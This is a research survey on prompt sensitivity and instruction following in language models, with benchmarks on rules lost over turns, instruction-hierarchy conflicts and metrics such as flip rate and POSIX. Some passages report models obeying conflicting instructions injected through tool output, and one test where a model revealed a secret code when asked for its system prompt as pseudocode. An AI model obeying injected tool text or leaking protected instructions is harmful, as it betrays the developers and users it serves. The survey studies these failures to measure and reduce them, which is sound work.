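A model may follow a rule at first but stop later in the conversation. *StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) measured this with 240 scripted conversations of four to eight turns. The simulated user added, changed and withdrew rules, such as a word limit or a banned word, with at most three in force at once. Llama 3.1 8B followed 88.7% of the active rules at the first turn and 65.3% at the eighth. It still followed withdrawn rules 11% of the time.

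Factors other than length could also have caused this decline. The first turn had one or two rules, later turns could have three, and only later turns required the model to take account of changes.

When a system prompt asked the model to keep track of the current rules by writing them down before each answer, the overall share of active rules it followed fell from 79.3% to 58.7%, and the share of conversations without any error fell from 27.5% to 8.8%. The lists it wrote were correct only 0.3% of the time, so it was often answering from an incorrect list.

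Correct lists alone did not solve the problem either. After Varshney and Yadav trained the model to track the rules, it listed them correctly on 92% of turns in conversations like those it had trained on, but it followed withdrawn rules more than twice as often as before. In a separate test, they gave the original model the correct list at every turn, which raised the share of active rules it followed from 79.9% to 87.1–87.7%, depending on how they wrote the list. When the list contained only active rules, the model followed withdrawn rules about as often as it did without a list (14.8% compared with 13.0%). When the list also named the withdrawn rules, under a heading telling the model not to follow them, that rate rose to 38.0%. If larger models behave the same way, a forum that drops a rule should delete it from the policy page instead of marking it as withdrawn.

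Results from an 8-billion-parameter model are a poor guide to how the strongest models behave, and there is less evidence on long conversations with those models. Kutomanov describes SEQUOR, a 2026 test in which models must follow rules from real conversations across 50 turns. Compliance with a single rule fell by more than 11% between the first turn and the last, and compliance with several rules fell by more than 38%. An LLM judge scored these conversations too. In an older test with dialogues of up to 20 turns, the average share of rules that three models followed fell from 81% to 64%. Repeating all the rules at the end of the input raised compliance by 22.3 points, which suggests that part of the difficulty was finding rules scattered through the conversation.

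An agent's behaviour can also change from one run to the next. An organisation whose agent handles the same kind of request every day needs it to follow the policy every time. If an agent succeeds on 90% of runs and the runs are independent, it succeeds eight times in a row only 43% of the time. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so an agent with a 90% average might always succeed on most tasks and often fail on a few. Testers have to repeat each task to find out whether the failures are concentrated in this way.

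A test that measures only task success can miss broken rules. For example, an agent might issue the refund a customer asked for but skip an identity check that the policy required. Huang and colleagues point out that most tests of agents score a whole run only by whether the agent completed its task. Their examples include τ-bench, in which agents use tools and talk to users.

In *Harness-IF*, agents ran each task three times, and the share of rules an agent kept differed by 15.6 points on average between its best and worst runs. With 10 to 27 scored rules per task, that is about two to four rules. The difference is larger than the 13.7-point gap between the best and worst of the 12 models, so one run per task would be a poor basis for choosing between them. Some of the variation probably comes from the LLM judge.

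### Conflicts between layers

Sometimes no answer can satisfy every layer. *Hierarchical Alignment* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system prompt that requires every answer in JSON, perhaps because other software will read it, and a user who asks for an advertisement in plain text. Neither the developer nor the user has done anything wrong, and the user may not know the rule exists. Yang and colleagues argue that research on conflicting instructions has concentrated on deliberate attacks and neglected such everyday cases.

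The instruction hierarchy is meant to settle such conflicts. In the version used for *IHEval*, a benchmark by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), system messages rank highest, followed by user messages, conversation history and tool outputs. The model should ignore a lower-ranked instruction only where it conflicts with a higher-ranked one. In the example, the user should still get the advertisement, but in JSON.

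*IHEval* tested 13 models, now several generations old, in three settings. The reference setting put all the instructions in a single user message. The aligned setting put them in separate layers that agreed. In the conflict setting, a lower layer contradicted a higher one, and the score measured how well the model followed the higher instruction. The table shows average scores over nine tasks.

| Model | Reference | Aligned | Conflict |
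|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.9 | 91.0 | 70.0 |
| Qwen-2 72B | 87.6 | 85.7 | 47.8 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 85.9 | 85.1 | 30.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.3 | 78.8 | 14.0 |

Llama 3.1 70B lost 13.5 points when the instructions were split between layers, even without any conflict. The averages include some deliberate attacks, but ordinary conflicts also caused large losses. When a user's formatting request contradicted a formatting rule in the system message, GPT-4o's score fell from 85.6 to 49.5. Under the strict scoring, a model also lost marks if it tried to satisfy both instructions or asked which one to follow.

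Recent models do much better, at least when a developer's rule conflicts with a user's request. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on such conflicts, and on average they followed the system prompt's rule 84.6% of the time. GPT-5.4 followed it 98.3% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 93.1% and Qwen3 235B 60.4%. The models scored 96.6% on similar tasks without a conflict, so general incompetence doesn't explain most of the failures. The researchers work for HiddenLayer, an AI security company with a commercial interest in how reliable models appear.

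| What the system prompt's rule governs | Rule kept, average of 32 configurations (%) |
|---|---|
| Permitted topics and opinions | 93.8 |
| What a tool may be used on | 91.5 |
| Format, wording and language | 84.5 |
| Accuracy and completeness of reported information | 84.5 |
| Disclosure of information | 82.0 |
| Which tools the model may use | 71.0 |

The low score for the choice of tools comes mainly from the ban on all tools, which models obeyed only 53.2% of the time, compared with 89.5% for a ban on one tool. A total ban probably conflicts with a stronger default, because models normally use an available tool when the user's request calls for one.

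The high score for permitted topics contrasts with *COMPASS*, where Choi and colleagues found that chatbots correctly handled only 13% to 40% of plainly forbidden requests. *COMPASS* required an explicit refusal, while McCauley and colleagues' *IH-BENCHMARK* generally accepted any answer that followed the rule. Each *IH-BENCHMARK* test also centres on a single rule, whereas each *COMPASS* chatbot had many, so a company with a long list of restrictions should not expect to score 94%.

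Stricter wording raised compliance considerably in *IH-BENCHMARK*. On 99 conflicts in which the user directly asked the model to break the rule, average compliance was 78.3% when the system prompt simply stated the rule, and 93.2% when it also told the model, among other things, to ignore attempts to override the rule. When McCauley and colleagues also prescribed the exact refusal, the average fell to 85.0%. The model then had to produce that refusal as well as keep the rule, so the drop does not show that it broke the original rule more often. Choi and colleagues gained almost nothing from stronger wording, possibly because their additions covered how to refuse, not the conflict itself.

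The models were less reliable when the conflicting instruction came from text returned by a tool. On average, they kept to the user's task 69.6% of the time. Grok 4.20 scored 92.7% on conflicts between the system prompt and the user but only 61.2% when the conflicting instruction came from a tool. An organisation that tests only conversations with users would miss this weakness.

Huang and colleagues also ran a pilot experiment on conflicts among five layers of a coding agent's prompt stack. They wrote four pairs of incompatible style rules and put the two rules in each pair in different layers. They then swapped the rules so that one being easier to follow would not always favour the same layer. Nine models, older than most of those in the main benchmark, completed 916 runs, and 889 of these had a clear winner.

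To summarise the results, the researchers gave each layer a strength, *s*, chosen to fit its wins and losses against the others. Under this method, known as the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that layer A prevails over layer B is:

P(A prevails over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(*s*_B − *s*_A))

| Layer | Average rank (1 = strongest) | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Project file | 2.22 | 0.65 |
| User's request | 2.22 | 0.60 |
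| System prompt | 2.22 | 0.57 |
| Tool description | 3.78 | −0.53 |
| Skill description | 4.56 | −1.29 |

By this formula, a system prompt would override a skill description in about 87% of conflicts, but the user's request in only 49%. The tie among the top three layers doesn't fit the idea that the latest instruction always wins, since the user's request comes last in the prompt. It also doesn't fit a hierarchy that places the system prompt above the user. For style rules, the lack of such a hierarchy isn't necessarily a fault, because a developer may intend a style as a default that users can change.

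The ranking is an average tendency, and only six of the nine models reproduced the full order, in which the top three layers come first, then tool descriptions, then skill descriptions. It also rests on four artificial conflicts about style, which are weak evidence about rules with more serious consequences, such as a ban on deleting files. Models may still follow a layer that ranks low in conflicts. In the main benchmark, where each rule was in only one layer, agents followed 78.6% of the rules in skill descriptions and 73.6% of those in system prompts, although the layers held different rules. A skill's author could therefore test its instructions alone, find that they work, and still have them overridden by a conflicting project file that someone else wrote.

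Priority between layers cannot settle a conflict within one layer. Yang and colleagues leave out contradictions between instructions of equal authority, which they consider relatively rare. Such contradictions could easily arise in the forum's prompt, where the staff write both the harassment policy and the example posts. Suppose one example shows an insult to a politician with the decision "allow", which was correct before the staff extended the policy to public figures. If the example stays in the prompt, the model receives a rule that requires flagging the post about the mayor and an example that suggests allowing it. The model may not be able to tell which text is newer unless the prompt includes that information.

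## Why do models respond to prompts in these ways?

If the forum's model allows the insult to the mayor after the staff have banned it, the output alone doesn't show what went wrong. The model may have missed the new rule or followed the outdated example, or its training may have made "allow" the more likely answer regardless of the policy. Researchers have tested some explanations by changing the supposed cause and checking whether the model's behaviour changed. Others fit the known results but are only plausible.

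### The form of a prompt as evidence

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a vast amount of text, mostly from the internet. The model learns to use both the content and the form of a prompt to predict which text is likely to follow. For example, if bullet points are more common in staff handbooks and long paragraphs in essays, the model may learn to continue a rule written as a bullet point differently from the same rule written in a long paragraph.

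McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, used this idea to predict where models would fail. They expected models to be more accurate on common tasks than on rare ones, and more accurate when the correct answer was a likely piece of text. One task was to decode a message by shifting every letter a fixed number of places in the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one, even though the rule fully determines the answer in both cases. With a rarely used shift of 12 places, GPT-4 decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet".

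Training models to reason reduced the problem. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found that OpenAI's o1-preview did about as well on rare versions of five tasks as on common ones. But its accuracy at decoding messages still ranged from 47% to 92%, depending on how likely the answer was. When the researchers made two of the tasks harder, the gap between common and rare versions reappeared. Both studies used models that are now old, and current ones may solve these puzzles easily.

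A policy that permits insults is a little like a rare cipher, because it makes "allow" the correct answer for text that people usually condemn. This could explain why models follow rules less reliably when the rules go against their defaults. But neither study tested written policies, and the 2023 analysis did not cover the later training that teaches models to follow instructions. That training also affects what a model flags or refuses, so some defaults may come from it instead.

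The content of an instruction clearly matters too. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described invented languages to several models in plain English, without examples. Correct answers looked unlike ordinary text, so imitating familiar patterns would often have produced errors. At least one model clearly followed each rule, and some translations matched the answer key exactly. The results are preliminary, and the models' output still tended strongly toward familiar-sounding text.

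Next-word prediction may not be the only cause of sensitivity to form, because people show a similar sensitivity. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), 142 people and 46 models answered questions about cause and effect. Minor changes to a question's context or framing often caused errors in both groups.

*How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) suggests that wording also affects which kind of judgment a model makes. The researchers asked three small models how pairs of sentences were related, using prompts that drew attention to support, contradiction or missing information. The models' answers about the same pairs changed with the prompt. A similar effect might explain why Gupta and Tanwisuth's prompts about refusal made models refuse more requests, both safe and unsafe. This is only a plausible extension, since Kim and colleagues compared outputs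 and did not look for a mechanism inside the models.

### How two prompts with the same meaning move apart

A model processes a prompt in stages, and at each stage it represents the text as a long list of numbers. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) explains prompt sensitivity by comparing these lists for prompts that mean the same thing.

Let *h*₀ and *h*₁ be the representations of two such prompts at one stage, and let *P*(*y* | *h*) be the probability that the model then gives to a next token *y*, such as "flag". The gradient, *g*, measures how quickly the logarithm of that probability changes as each number in *h*₀ changes. If the two representations are close, the difference in output is roughly the gradient multiplied by the difference between them:

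log *P*(*y* | *h*₁) − log *P*(*y* | *h*₀) ≈ *g* · (*h*₁ − *h*₀)

This is a first-order Taylor expansion. It works like estimating how far a road climbs by multiplying its slope by the distance travelled, and it becomes less accurate over longer distances. A standard result, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, then gives an approximate upper limit:

|log *P*(*y* | *h*₁) − log *P*(*y* | *h*₀)| ≤ size of *g* × distance between *h*₀ and *h*₁

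If either the gradient or the distance were close to zero, the two prompts would have to produce almost the same output. Liu and Chu measured both in 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters, using 12 templates for multiple-choice questions. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the distance grew from almost 0 at the first stage to about 70 at the last. The gradient shrank, but not by enough to compensate, so the upper limit on the difference between the outputs rose. An image classifier they trained for comparison brought pictures of the same kind of object closer together at most of its stages.

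That comparison is imperfect. The researchers rescaled the image representations to a standard length, but a distance of 70 is impossible between lists rescaled that way, so some of the growth may reflect larger numbers at later stages. A language model also can't discard wording as freely as an image classifier can discard the angle of a photograph, because the correct next token may depend on the exact wording, as when a user asks for a direct quotation.

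A high upper limit allows a large change in output but does not cause one, so Liu and Chu also tested the cause directly. They ran the model on one prompt, replaced its representation at a chosen stage with the one from the other prompt, and let the model continue. In the 4-billion-parameter Qwen1.5, the average difference in log probability was 2.49 without the replacement, or about a twelvefold difference in probability. It fell to 1.66 when the representation was replaced a quarter of the way through, to 1.06 at the halfway point, and to 0.73, or about a twofold difference, at three quarters. The difference fell in all 11 models. This is good evidence that wording affects the output through the gap between representations. It is weaker evidence about why the gap arises, because copying one prompt's representation into the other's run would be expected to make the outputs more alike whatever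 caused the gap.

Typing errors usually moved the representations furthest, followed by stray spaces and punctuation, and then by synonyms. Typing errors break familiar words into unusual tokens, which may be why they also did more damage than paraphrases in *Brittlebench*.

In nine of the 11 models, the template accounted for more of the variation in output scores than the question did. The model converts these raw scores into probabilities, so a template could raise the scores of all four options without changing which one scores highest. Some templates asked for a letter or ended with "Answer:", while others stopped after the last option, so they didn't all make the same request. In Corsi and colleagues' study of essay marking, the prompt accounted for at most 2% of the variation in final marks from much larger models.

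### Instability behind an unchanged answer

An interaction is the effect a group of words has beyond the effects of its individual words and any smaller groups within it. In "He is a green hand", "green" and "hand" together mean a beginner, which neither word means alone. To measure an interaction, researchers hide words and record how the model's score for the correct answer changes. Suppose the score is 0 with both words hidden, 0.2 with only "green" visible, 0.1 with only "hand" visible and 2.0 with both visible. The interaction is 2.0 − 0.2 − 0.1 + 0 = 1.7. The model's score for a full text equals the sum of all the interactions in it plus the score when every word is hidden.

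Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, calculated interactions for 50 open models, mainly on multiple-choice questions. They made small changes to the template around each question and its options but kept the wording of both fixed. In one example, a model was asked which animal does not lay eggs, and changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" led it to switch from the correct answer, dogs, to a wrong one. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" only fell from 0.62 to 0.61. The interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06, so those words no longer favoured the correct answer.

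The researchers called an interaction unstable if it changed direction, more than doubled or fell by more than half. In their case studies, 60% to 80% of the important interactions were unstable even when the model's answer stayed the same. The changes can offset one another, or be too small in total to alter the answer. If the forum's model gives the same decision under two versions of the policy, it may have reached that decision in different ways, and the two versions might have led to different decisions on a slightly different post.

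Four factors were associated with lower instability:

- Models that developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions were steadier than the same models before fine-tuning.
- Larger models were steadier than smaller ones in the same series.
- Dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, were steadier than mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts.
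- Worked examples in the prompt made models steadier, and for most models the first example helped most.

All four factors mainly stabilized interactions among a few words and had little effect on interactions involving more than two thirds of the words. A rule with several conditions and exceptions may depend on these larger interactions, so even a large, fine-tuned model might still respond to it unstably. Qin and colleagues did not test this on policies.

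Their method requires the model to score many incomplete sentences that no user would write, and the model may handle normal text differently. The interactions also describe where the score changed, but not what in the model's computation caused the change. The finding about size does not always hold, since in *ROBORMBENCH* larger models were more sensitive to wording.

### Three ways to break the instruction hierarchy

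When a model obeys a user's request that conflicts with a system prompt, it may have failed at any of three stages. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, distinguish them using the reasoning that models write before they answer:

- **Identification:** the reasoning leaves out or misstates a relevant instruction.
- **Conflict resolution:** the reasoning includes the relevant instructions but gives priority to the wrong one.
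- **Realisation:** the reasoning reaches the right conclusion, but the answer breaks the rule anyway.

The researchers took conflicts from *IHEval* and inserted zero, four or eight unrelated exchanges between the system prompt and the user's conflicting message. They tested Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6 35B and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A program checked whether each answer followed the system prompt. For each failure, a language model then read the reasoning behind the answer to find the first stage that went wrong.

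The stage at which models most often failed varied with the model, the type of rule and the length of the conversation. On rules about format and wording, Qwen's failures came mostly from giving priority to the wrong instruction when the user's message directly followed the system prompt. As the conversation grew, Qwen increasingly missed the system prompt's rule instead. Gemma broke few of these rules, and its failures shifted in the same direction. On safety rules, Qwen's failures still came mostly from getting the priority wrong, while most of Claude's came after correct reasoning. In one safety test, the system prompt contained a secret code and an instruction not to reveal it. When the user asked for the system prompt as pseudocode, the model noted in its reasoning that the code must not appear, but included it in the answer.

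A separate test with Gemma shows that a model can break a rule it is able to recognise. The system prompt required answers in English, and the user's last message asked for French. Gemma answered in English in 61.7% of cases with one inserted exchange and in none with eight. When the researchers asked it only whether the user's message conflicted with an earlier instruction, it was almost always right at every conversation length. Similarly, in *COMPASS*, a very small filter model recognised requests that the chatbots wrongly answered.

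The diagnosis depends on written reasoning, which may not match the computation that produced the answer. Kariyappa and Suh treat this reasoning as evidence, not as a complete record. They define an unnoticed conflict as a resolution failure but score it as an identification failure, which may make missed instructions look more common than they are.

### Cases the policy leaves open

A model can also follow every written rule and still not do what the people who wrote the rules wanted. The forum's policy bans insults but may not cover a member who quotes an insult to complain about it. This is underspecification, which *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines as leaving out essential requirements so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible.

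One study collected 60 requirements for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. Each prompt stated ten of the 20 requirements for its task, and the study checked three models' outputs against all 20. Leaving a requirement out lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6% on average. But in 41.1% of cases, a model still met the missing requirement at least 98% of the time. This was more common for requirements about format (70.7%) and less common for those that applied only under certain conditions (22.9%), such as warning travellers about the weather. Exceptions in a moderation policy are usually conditional too, so models may guess them poorly when a prompt omits them.

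These guesses were also less stable than compliance with stated requirements. The rate at which a model met a requirement varied more than twice as much between prompts when the prompts didn't state it. Those prompts stated different sets of other requirements, so the variation isn't purely an effect of wording. In a comparison of successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3, the rate fell by more than 20% after an update for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. When the prompt didn't ask for text that was easy to skim, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce it. The prompts were the same, so the difference must have come from the model.

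Stating every requirement is only a partial solution, because these models too followed each rule less reliably as the list grew. Many additions would also be redundant, since models met, without being told, 65.2% of the requirements that the researchers took from developers' existing prompts.

### Which explanation fits which failure?

| Failure | Best available explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
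| Rewording flips a decision | The two wordings have different internal representations | Direct intervention in 11 small models |
| A decision stays the same after the policy changes | Training made the old decision more likely | Fits tests on puzzles, but untested on policies |
| A clearer prompt makes the model stricter | The wording draws attention to one kind of answer | Plausible, with indirect support from three small models |
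| A user's request overrides the system prompt | The model misses the rule, ranks it wrongly or fails to carry it out | Written reasoning from three models |
| Behaviour changes on a point the prompt doesn't mention | The model fills the gap from its training | Experiments that withheld requirements and compared model versions |

Each explanation is incomplete. Liu and Chu's upper limit applies to any two similar prompts, so it can't distinguish an unwanted flip from a correct response to a small change in meaning. The three stages of hierarchy failure concern conflicts between instructions, so they don't explain why a model misapplies a single vague rule. Underspecification can't explain the errors in *GMP*, where models flagged insults even though the prompt allowed anything it didn't expressly forbid.

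None of these explanations can yet tell the forum's staff which posts will flip after a particular edit.

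## How is the sensitivity of one prompt measured?

To measure their prompt's sensitivity, the forum's staff choose a set of posts, write several versions of the policy page that should mean the same thing, and check that they do. They then run the model more than once on each post under each version and compare the decisions. They keep the model, its settings and the rest of the prompt stack fixed.

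The flip rate depends on which posts are tested. Suppose 5% of the forum's posts are borderline, and a rewording flips 20% of those and none of the others. The flip rate will be 20% on borderline posts and 1% on a random sample. Testing a random sample shows how many members the rewording would affect, while testing borderline posts finds flips with far fewer runs.

### Writing the variants

People can write variants of a prompt by hand. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, wrote 12 prompts for each of several sets of exam and programming questions, three in each of four styles: a plain question, an assigned role, an emotional appeal and a requirement about the output. Writing by hand is slow, so hand-written sets of variants are usually small.

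A language model can paraphrase much faster than a person can. In *What Did I Do Wrong?*, Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024) asked models to rephrase a task description by changing its length or adding unnecessary words. They used 30 versions, including the original, and found that using more made little difference. However, a model may favour certain kinds of rewording and repeat itself. In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) generated 10,000 variations of one prompt with ChatGPT and cut them to 100 by deleting those that were too similar to others.

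Another method is back-translation, in which software translates the text into a second language and back. This changes the vocabulary and sentence structure, but it can also change a rule's meaning. "Members may not insult each other" could come back as "members might not insult each other", which is a prediction rather than a ban.

Format changes are the least likely to alter a prompt's meaning. Sclar and colleagues wrote a grammar that treats a prompt as a series of fields, each with a label, a separator and a space for text. Their software can put the label "Passage" in capitals, replace a colon with a dash or number the options with Roman numerals, but it never changes the label's words. A new format can still cause the scoring software to misread answers. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), an audit of small open models, excluded its format variant from its sensitivity measure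 because the variant had interfered with scoring on one question set.

### Checking that the meaning is the same

If a paraphrase changes the policy, a model that correctly follows the new text will look unstable. The verbose policy in the Spotify experiments may have had this effect, because it lowered the threshold for what counts as hate speech.

Automatic similarity scores are a weak safeguard against paraphrases that change a prompt's meaning. Zhuo and colleagues had two versions of GPT-4 rewrite users' requests, then corrected the results by hand. The rewrites averaged 0.93 to 0.95 out of 1 on BERTScore, an automatic measure of how similar two texts are, but human annotators judged that the original and the rewrite had the same meaning in only 88% to 92% of the pairs they checked. One word can reverse a rule while leaving the rest of the text identical, so a high average score doesn't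 guarantee that a particular paraphrase keeps the original meaning.

Bellibatlu and colleagues also checked mechanically that the vocabulary of their paired instructions fit the task and that the two instructions in a pair were not near-duplicates, which would make any model look stable. But no mechanical check can establish that two instructions require the same judgment.

A person has to decide whether each new version changes the rule, but the work is manageable because the policy text is the same for every post. Ten versions need ten careful readings whether the test contains 100 posts or 10,000. The staff could also ask moderators to apply each version to a few borderline posts. If the moderators' decisions shift in the same direction as the model's, the new version has probably changed the rule.

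### Flip rate and the noise floor

The simplest measure is the flip rate, the share of posts that receive different decisions under two versions, *p* and *p′*:

flip rate = number of posts where *d(p, x)* ≠ *d(p′, x)* / number of posts

The flip rate is the share of items on which the model's decision changes between two runs. Calculating it doesn't require knowing the correct decisions, but it includes run-to-run noise, because some decisions change even when the prompt stays the same. The flip rate between identical runs is the noise floor, and only flips above it count as prompt sensitivity. To measure both rates, Bellibatlu and colleagues had the model judge each item four times, twice under each of two wordings. If decisions change on six items in 100 after a rewording and on four after a repeat of the same prompt, the rewording accounts for about two of the six.

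With only 100 posts, a difference of two could easily be due to chance. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) tests such differences with a bootstrap, and the forum could do the same. The software draws 100 posts at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference. It does this 1,000 times. If the difference is zero or negative in more than about 5% of the 1,000 samples, the evidence for an effect is weak.

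Subtracting the noise floor can make a noisy model look insensitive to wording, as it did with DeepSeek V4 Flash's ratings of summaries. To see why, suppose the model flags a post with probability *a* under one wording and *b* under the other, and that the runs are independent. The decisions under the two wordings differ with probability *a*(1 − *b*) + *b*(1 − *a*). Repeats of the same wording differ with probability 2*a*(1 − *a*) or 2*b*(1 − *b*). Subtracting the average of the two repeat rates leaves:

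excess flip rate = (*a* − *b*)²

If the rewording changes the model's answer from always "flag" to always "allow", the excess is 100%. The excess stays small whenever the probabilities shift without reversing completely. A fall in the probability of "flag" from 95% to 60% gives an excess of only 12%, and a fall from 60% to 50% gives 1%. In a pilot that Bellibatlu and colleagues discarded, a wrong setting made the model noisy enough to hide the whole effect of rewording, and the mistake was not visible in the output. The staff should check the noise floor as well as the difference.

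How many times to run a prompt depends on what the staff want to know. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single run of Llama 3.1 8B gave the same label as the majority of 20 runs for 92.5% of prompts. The paper recommends at least three runs for 95% reliability. Estimating how often a model fails on a given prompt takes more runs. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that such estimates settled after about 20 to 50. For a post that the model flags half the time, the standard error is still 11 percentage points after 20 runs and 7 after 50.

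When an edit changes something specific, its effect can also be compared with that of ordinary rewording. Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing a single sentence changed 14.1% of the answers, so the gender swap result is not good evidence of gender bias. In their main experiments, the researchers also matched the share of words that each edit changed, since a longer edit could change more answers by itself. The same method did detect a clear gender bias when they applied it to a task of guessing people's occupations from biographies.

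Where the model's probabilities are available, Yang and colleagues recommend measures that compare them directly and so register shifts that the flip rate misses. One is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If *P* and *Q* are the model's probabilities for each answer under the two wordings, and *M* is their average, then:

JSD = ½ KL(*P*, *M*) + ½ KL(*Q*, *M*), where KL(*P*, *M*) = Σ *P*(answer) × log₂ [*P*(answer) / *M*(answer)]

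The sum runs over the possible answers. The result is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when the two wordings lead to different answers with certainty. For the fall from 95% to 60%, it is 0.14. In the researchers' tests, measures of this kind detected real effects far more reliably than the flip rate.

### Comparing many versions

Suppose the forum tests ten paraphrases of its policy, and the model flags a post under seven of them. The ten paraphrases form 45 pairs, and the model's decisions differ in 7 × 3 = 21 of these. Two different paraphrases picked at random therefore lead to different decisions about the post 47% of the time.

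Errica and colleagues measure the same disagreement with entropy, which is 0 when all the versions give the same answer and highest when the answers are evenly split. With *p*(*y*) as the share of versions that give answer *y*, and *C* possible answers, the sensitivity for one post is:

sensitivity = −Σ *p*(*y*) ln *p*(*y*) / ln *C*

With two possible answers, dividing by ln 2 gives the entropy in bits. For the post in the example, it is −(0.7 log₂ 0.7 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3) ≈ 0.88 bits. Entropy is not a percentage of flips, since it is still 0.47 bits when nine of the ten versions agree, although only 20% of pairs disagree.

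Because this measure needs no correct answers, it can be used to find difficult cases before anyone has labelled them. Errica and colleagues used it on a task in which Llama 3 70B sorted questions by the kind of answer they called for. The ten questions with the highest sensitivity were all about dates, such as when the telephone was invented, and the prompt hadn't made it clear that a date belonged in the category "Number". After the researchers added a sentence saying so, accuracy on these questions across 30 rewordings rose from 51% to 86%. The forum could likewise rank its posts by sensitivity and read the top ones to see whether the prompt is missing a rule.

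Entropy doesn't show whether similar posts receive similar treatment. For that, Errica and colleagues define consistency, which compares two posts, *x* and *x′*, that belong to the same class, for example two that both break the policy:

consistency = 1 − ½ Σ |*p*(*y* | *x*) − *p*(*y* | *x′*)|

If seven of ten prompt versions flag one insult and four flag another, the consistency is 1 − ½(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.7. The researchers average this over all pairs in a class, so somebody has to label the posts first. They take high consistency to mean that rewordings cause similar mistakes throughout the class. But the formula compares only how many versions flagged each post, not which ones. If versions one to five flag one insult and versions six to ten flag the other, consistency is a perfect 1 even though no version treats the two posts alike.

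Zhuo and colleagues' PromptSensiScore compares correctness instead of the answers themselves. *Y* is 1 if the model's answer under a version is correct and 0 if it is wrong:

score for one case = Σ |*Y*(*pᵢ*) − *Y*(*pⱼ*)| over all pairs of versions / number of pairs

The full score is the average over all cases. If 11 of 12 versions give the correct answer on a case, 11 of the 66 pairs differ and that case scores 0.17. When there are only two decisions, the answer changes whenever its correctness does, so the score is the flip rate averaged over all pairs. With more options, the score misses a switch from one wrong answer to another. Zhuo and colleagues generally consider a model robust if its score is below 0.1. That standard may be too loose for moderation, since a score of 0.1 means two versions of the policy would disagree on one post in ten.

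### The spread between best and worst

Performance spread is the accuracy of a prompt's best version minus the accuracy of its worst. It is easy to understand, but measuring it over many versions takes a lot of computation. Testing 320 formats on all of 1,000 test items takes 320,000 runs.

Sclar and colleagues' FormatSpread needs fewer runs because it concentrates on the formats most likely to be the best or the worst. It keeps a range of plausible accuracies for each format. Each round, it draws one value at random from each range, tests the format with the highest draw on another 20 items, and updates that format's range. A format with few results has a wide range, so it sometimes gets a high draw and is tested again. After half the runs, the program searches for the lowest accuracy instead. With 51,200 runs, its estimate was within one point of the true spread on average, compared with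 four points when every format was tested equally often.

Improving a format one small change at a time would not work as well. When the researchers made two small format changes in a row, accuracy moved in the same direction both times in only about a third of cases, the rate expected if the three accuracies were in random order.

The measured spread can grow but not shrink as researchers try more versions. Sclar and colleagues estimate that going from 10 to 20 formats would widen it by at least five points on about 17% of tasks. Studies that tried different numbers of versions are therefore hard to compare.

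Chance also widens the spread. Suppose ten wordings all have a true accuracy of 80%, and the staff test each on a separate sample of 100 posts. The highest and lowest measured accuracies will typically differ by about 12 points. Using the same posts for every wording reduces this error but doesn't remove it. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found that even with 200 examples, the prompt that most often ranked first typically did so in no more than 60% of the test conditions. The spread also doesn't show predictive multiplicity, which is when wordings with similar accuracy give different answers for the same posts.

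### Written answers

A flip is hard to define when the model writes a paragraph instead of "flag" or "allow". Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, avoid the problem by comparing probabilities. They collect the model's response to each of *N* versions of a prompt and calculate how likely each response would have been under the other versions:

POSIX for one case = 1 / [*N*(*N* − 1)] × Σ (1 / *Lⱼ*) × |ln [*P*(*yⱼ* | *xᵢ*) / *P*(*yⱼ* | *xⱼ*)]|

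Here *yⱼ* is the response to version *xⱼ*, *Lⱼ* is its length in tokens, and the sum covers all pairs of versions. Dividing by length keeps long responses from dominating the sum. The index for a whole test is the average over its cases.

If the model answers "flag" under two versions of the forum's policy, but with probabilities of 95% and 60%, POSIX is ln(0.95 / 0.60) ≈ 0.46, while the flip rate is zero. POSIX also detects a change from one wrong answer to another, which accuracy-based measures miss. However, it can rise when the model only rewords the same answer. It is also hard to interpret because it has no upper limit.

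| Measure | Needs correct answers | Needs the model's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | No | No |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | No | Yes |
| Sensitivity (entropy) | No | No |
| Consistency | Yes | No |
| PromptSensiScore | Yes | No |
| Performance spread | Yes | No |
| POSIX | No | Yes |

### Many prompts from few runs

Maia Polo and colleagues' method, PromptEval, estimates the whole distribution of accuracy over a large set of prompts, because the best and worst scores give little information about how a typical wording would perform. The median is the accuracy of a typical prompt. The 95th percentile is a rough guide to what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th percentile to what an inexperienced user might get.

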